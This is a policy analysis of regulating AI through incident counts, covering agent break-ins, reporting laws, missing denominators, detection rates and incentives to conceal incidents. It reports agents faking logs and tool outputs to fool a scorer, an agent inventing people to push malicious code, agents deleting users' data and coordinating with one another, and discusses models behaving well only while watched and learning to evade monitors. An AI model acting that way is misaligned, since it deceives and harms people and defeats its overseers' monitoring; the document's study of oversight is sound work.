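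Limits on counted events therefore suit unauthorised agent actions better than biological weapons. For weapons, a regulator would have to rely more on tests of safeguards, such as how often jailbreaks succeed, and on the security of model weights. The regulator should also avoid combining all incidents into one total. Agent break-ins could make up most of that total, so a developer could lower it by reducing break-ins while its protection against biological misuse got worse. BP made a similar mistake at Texas City when it treated a low personal injury rate as evidence of process safety.

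### A model that behaves well until it matters

Precursor limits face a different problem if a model can deliberately avoid causing precursors. A capable model might behave well while its developer could still stop it, and attempt harm only when it expected to succeed. The developer would then see very few incidents before the catastrophe, and might take the low count as proof of safety.

A year without break-ins makes it much less likely that a model is careless, but it can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that deliberately behaves well. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe and averages 0.1 break-ins a year, a 45% chance that it is careless and averages three, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous but deliberately behaves well. If the model has no break-ins in its first year, the chance that it is safe rises to 86% and the chance that it is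 careless falls to 4%, but the chance that it is dangerous nearly doubles, to almost 10%.

The July incident offers some evidence on both sides. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate. They altered some logs, though not the ones that produced the transcripts, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false tool outputs. The false outputs were easy to notice and appeared to be tests. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer. They were not patient or well hidden, and a model with a long-term plan would have had good reason not to attack Hugging Face.

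Supporters of precursor limits could hope that models will be bad at hiding what they do before they are good at it, so that their early attempts serve as precursors. A regulator could count attempts to alter logs or mislead a monitor and set a very low limit on them. But a developer that retrains its model whenever it catches such an attempt may teach the model to avoid getting caught. The regulator then couldn't tell from a falling count whether the model had become more honest or only better at hiding.

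One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If it is the last, a fall in incidents would be weaker evidence of safety for more capable models than for today's. A regulator could still stop because of a high count, but it would need other evidence, such as tests designed to expose deception, before proceeding on a low one.

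## Whether AI incident rates can be counted and kept honest

A count of break-ins is useful only if people have noticed most of them, agreed on what to include and measured how much work the agents did. For most uses of AI, nobody can measure that work.

### The missing denominator

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they happened. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) takes self-driving cars as the case where this works. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and the companies know how far their cars have driven. A regulator can therefore compare crashes per million miles between companies and from year to year.

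For most other uses of AI, the exposure is unknown. Nobody records how many deepfakes people make. Nearly all of America's 500 largest companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI has influenced. Santoro argues that without a denominator, nobody can tell whether a doubled incident count means systems are failing more often.

The invented figures in the table show four ways a reported count can double even when agents are no more likely to break in during an hour of work.

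| Situation | Break-ins | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Agents do twice as much work | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Monitoring improves | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff report everything they notice | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The definition now includes failed attempts | 40, plus 40 failed attempts | 40 | 20 |

Anthropic's incident count rose from zero to three in July 2026 because the company searched its old test runs, not because its models had suddenly become worse. Definitions also vary widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards that classed the closure of a safety team as a hazard, in an explanation labelled as AI-generated (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)). The closure involved no action by an AI system, so anyone who added the monitor's hazards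 to its incidents would be counting management decisions along with software failures.

Even when exposure is measurable, people have to choose which measure of it to use as the denominator. Santoro suggests three for health care: every output of the AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, and every patient visit in which the system is active. Suppose 12 patients come to harm in a hospital where the system produces a million outputs, informs 20,000 decisions and is active in 4,000 visits. The rate is 12 per million outputs, 6 per 10,000 decisions or 3 per 1,000 visits. Showing that the AI caused the harm would also require a comparison with patients treated without it.

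Incident rates are easier to measure for AI agents than for hospitals, at least when the agents run on the developer's own servers. The developer can log every run and its length, and investigators can usually trace a break-in to a particular agent.

But a developer could also lower its rate by adding harmless work. If it records ten break-ins in 10 million hours of agent work, then has its agents spend another 10 million hours formatting spreadsheets, the rate halves even though the agents are no safer. Santoro wants health-care rates broken down by race, sex, insurance and type of treatment, so that a good average can't hide harm to one group. A regulator could similarly require separate rates for hacking tests, coding and office work.

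### What 122 test runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published a rare example of an incident count with a known denominator. In July 2026 it tested seven models on hacking into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

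Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%. But the rate differed greatly between models. The following figures come from AISI's counts of runs and actions for each model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 0.1% to 15% |
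| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

With a different mix of models, the same tests could have produced an overall rate of 3% or 20%.

The true uncertainty is also wider than these intervals, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but traced most to a single sustained line of activity, so a regulator could reasonably record 19 events, 10 or one.

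None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and behaviour. The tasks were hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat going beyond its task as the only way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. A developer that applied the 8.2% rate to a million ordinary runs would predict 82,000 with unsanctioned actions, but AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests and can't yet say how likely it is there.

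Agents also cause trouble in ordinary use. Kasirzadeh warned in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024) that users' inputs to a model may differ substantially from testers' and so lead to unexpected failures. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in only one of AISI's runs, but it also deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). A hacking test would not have measured the risk of such deletions.

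AISI's result is more useful for judging hacking tests, where several of the 2026 incidents began, than for estimating a rate for ordinary use. To estimate that rate, a developer would have to take a random sample of real runs, with its normal safeguards on, and have reviewers check them. The sample would need to be large. If 1 run in 10,000 contains an unsanctioned action, a sample of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none.

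### How much evidence a target needs

A clean record still sets an upper limit on how dangerous a system is likely to be. If each run has a probability p of an event, the chance of no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without an event, a regulator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events in that many runs would be less than 5%.

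The same rule works for time. A system-year is one AI system in use for one year. A harm limit of 1 in 10,000 system-years requires the 30,000 event-free system-years mentioned earlier. To show that a precursor happens less than once in 10 system-years, a regulator needs only about 30 without one, which ten systems could accumulate in three years. Evidence for hourly rates can build up even faster. Thirty million hours without a break-in would show that a developer has fewer than one per 10 million hours, and a developer whose agents work 50 million hours a year would reach that total in about seven months.

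However, a developer that only just meets the limit will rarely have such a clean record. With a precursor limit of 1 in 10, a developer whose true rate is 1 in 20 has only a 22% chance of completing 30 system-years without an event, while one with a rate of 1 in 100 has a 74% chance. A single event raises the evidence needed from 30 system-years to about 47. A bad record takes much less time to recognise. At a true rate of 1 in 10, the chance of three or more events in the first five system-years is about 1.4%.

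These calculations assume that the rate stays constant, that events are independent, that the systems do the kind of work the limit is meant to cover, and that someone notices every event. Thirty systems built on one model could share a flaw, and if criminals publish a way to exploit it, all thirty could fail in the same week. A year of running them may therefore provide much less evidence about the rate than 30 independent years of operation.

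Detection matters even more. If monitoring detects a share d of events, the upper limit on the event rate after n system-years with no detected event is about 3/(d × n). With perfect detection, 30 clean system-years are enough to show a rate below one event per 10 system-years. A developer that detects only half of all events needs 60, and one that detects a tenth needs 300. If nobody knows what share the developer detects, a clean record is very little evidence that the rate is low.

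The assumption of a constant rate no longer holds when a developer introduces a new model. If a developer replaces its model every four months and each model must be assessed on its own record, it would need to run 90 systems at once to collect 30 system-years before the next replacement. The harm target would require 90,000 systems. A regulator could give a new model partial credit for its predecessor's record, for instance by counting ten system-years with the old model as one with the new, but nobody has evidence to support that ratio or any other.

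### What companies must report

A regulator can't calculate incident rates unless it learns about the incidents. California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and a similar requirement in New York begins in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

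| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the type of incident |
| Events that need not have hurt anyone | A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | The same | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights |
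| Exposure reported with the incident | Not required | Not required | Not required |

All three cover some precursors, but not the same ones. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU, but the American definitions leave out most break-ins that hurt nobody. The agent that invented people to get its code approved deceived a volunteer on a software project, not its own developer, so that incident would probably not count in California or New York either. AISI is also not a developer, so the American duties would not apply to its tests unless the model's developer had to report the same event.

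A large incident may also not clearly fit any reporting category. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki posts were not clearly either.

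OpenAI has since gone beyond these duties. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and described six earlier incidents. It committed to reporting incidents even before it has fully fixed the problem. But staff report them to its own senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

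The six incidents also show how hard it would be to base a limit on such disclosures. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that in one of them, a model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work. OpenAI counted this as one incident, but a regulator who wanted to know how often models do such things might count 27 and ask how many summaries OpenAI had checked.

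### How a limit can reward not looking

Suppose a regulator allows each developer ten reported break-ins by its AI agents a year. One developer has ten break-ins and good monitoring, so it finds and reports nine. Another has 40 but finds and reports only eight. Both meet the limit, and the second appears safer although its agents broke in four times as often. If better monitoring found three more of its break-ins, it would exceed the limit and might have to stop work. A limit on reported incidents therefore gives careless developers a reason not to improve their monitoring.

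A developer that finds a break-in can still avoid counting it. It can argue that an agent did not really "gain access", treat a hundred break-ins as one incident, move risky tests to a contractor the rule doesn't cover, or not report the break-in at all. Harm targets have a similar weakness, since companies can adjust a risk model to get a lower estimate. But a reviewer can question the model's assumptions, while an unrecorded break-in may leave the reviewer nothing to examine.

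Companies have been slow to disclose incidents even without a limit on them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident until outsiders did, and Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web. One of the six incidents in its September disclosure dated from October 2025, and The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late. Some of these delays, including Anthropic's, may have been innocent. But a limit would give companies another reason to stay silent, because each disclosure would bring them closer to a forced pause.

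### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The United States responded by creating a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, has agreed not to use the reports against the people who file them unless they involve a crime or an accident. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine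 or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file one. Reports could double in a year simply because pilots trust the system more. Aviation's accident rates instead come from the accidents that airlines must report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the flight hours they record. The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the airlines and the FAA. So aviation has one system for learning from mistakes and another for counting accidents, and only the first depends on promising people that they won't be punished.

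Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called in April 2024 for companies to report AI incidents much as airlines report crashes, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also compared AI with aviation at the Dreamforce conference on 15 September 2026. He named the FAA and the NTSB as models and said that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He later clarified that he was not equating the Hugging Face incident with a plane crash. He meant that "however small these accidents are", learning from them quickly might prevent much worse ones, according to Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*.

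This is a good argument for studying precursors, though not necessarily for limiting them. It also leaves out much of what makes aviation's system trustworthy. An airline doesn't decide whether the NTSB investigates its crash, but under OpenAI's framework, the company's own leaders decide which incidents to investigate. Altman also told the audience that the world should trust AI companies to do the right thing, while aviation's accident investigations don't depend on that kind of trust.

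Confidential reporting would also work differently for AI. It would suit an engineer who left a network connection open and is afraid of losing her job, but there are so few frontier developers that removing names would do little to hide which company was involved. A report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, for example, could only have come from one company. If a company could escape all consequences by reporting its own break-ins, the limit would no longer restrain it. A regulator could instead protect the individuals who report mistakes and still count the events against their employer.

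### Outside counts, planted incidents and fines

The most direct remedy is to have outsiders do the counting. They have already found events that companies missed or kept quiet. The Nightingale researchers reconstructed the deleted wiki pages from the site's edit history, and AISI was one of two outside testers that disclosed further cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But outsiders see only what leaves traces outside the company. An evaluator needs access to the developer's logs to measure exposure and to count escapes that ended inside the developer's network. No evaluator could do this for models that people download and run on their own computers.

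AISI's experience also shows that a capable outside body can miss incidents. Its agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, but staff noticed only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It is now adding some and checking past tests for behaviour it may have overlooked.

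An evaluator can measure how much a developer misses by planting incidents. Suppose it secretly adds 50 realistic break-ins to the logs and the developer's monitors catch 40. The detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 90%. If the developer reported eight real break-ins that year, the true number was probably around ten (8 ÷ 0.8). The regulator could then apply the limit to the corrected figure, so better monitoring would no longer make a developer look worse. In the earlier example, the developer that found nine of its ten break-ins would have a corrected count of ten, while the one that found eight out of 40 would have a count of 40 and exceed the limit.

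Two separate searches can give a similar estimate without planted events. If the developer finds 12 break-ins in its logs and the evaluator finds ten, six of which are also on the developer's list, the developer has found 60% of the evaluator's break-ins. Its 12 are then probably about 60% of the total, which would be 20. The two searches together found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

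Both methods can overestimate the detection rate. Planted break-ins resemble those that evaluators have already seen, and a break-in that is hard for one search to find is probably hard for the other. An agent that hides its tracks well might escape both. Still, a rough detection rate is much better than assuming the developer noticed everything.

The last remedy is to fine a company only for hiding an event, reporting it late or failing to keep proper logs. A company that exceeded the limit would have to stop the dangerous work until the cause was fixed, but it would not be fined for the count itself. Kasirzadeh similarly proposed in 2024 that a developer's financial obligations depend on how accurately it classifies the catastrophic risk of its models, so that it would pay for underestimating that risk.

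Such fines would have to be large, because a pause is expensive even when it isn't meant as a punishment. Suppose reporting a break-in leads to a pause that costs $50 million, and a company that hides one has a 10% chance of being caught. If caught, it must pause anyway and also pay a fine. The fine would have to exceed $450 million for reporting to cost less than hiding, on average. If the chance of being caught were 50%, the fine would only have to exceed $50 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

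Making incidents harder to conceal is therefore likely to work better than fines alone. California's law already protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and giving evaluators access to the logs would make a break-in still harder to hide. To avoid a pause that it might well have chosen itself, a developer would have to both persuade its staff to keep quiet and alter records that outsiders could check.
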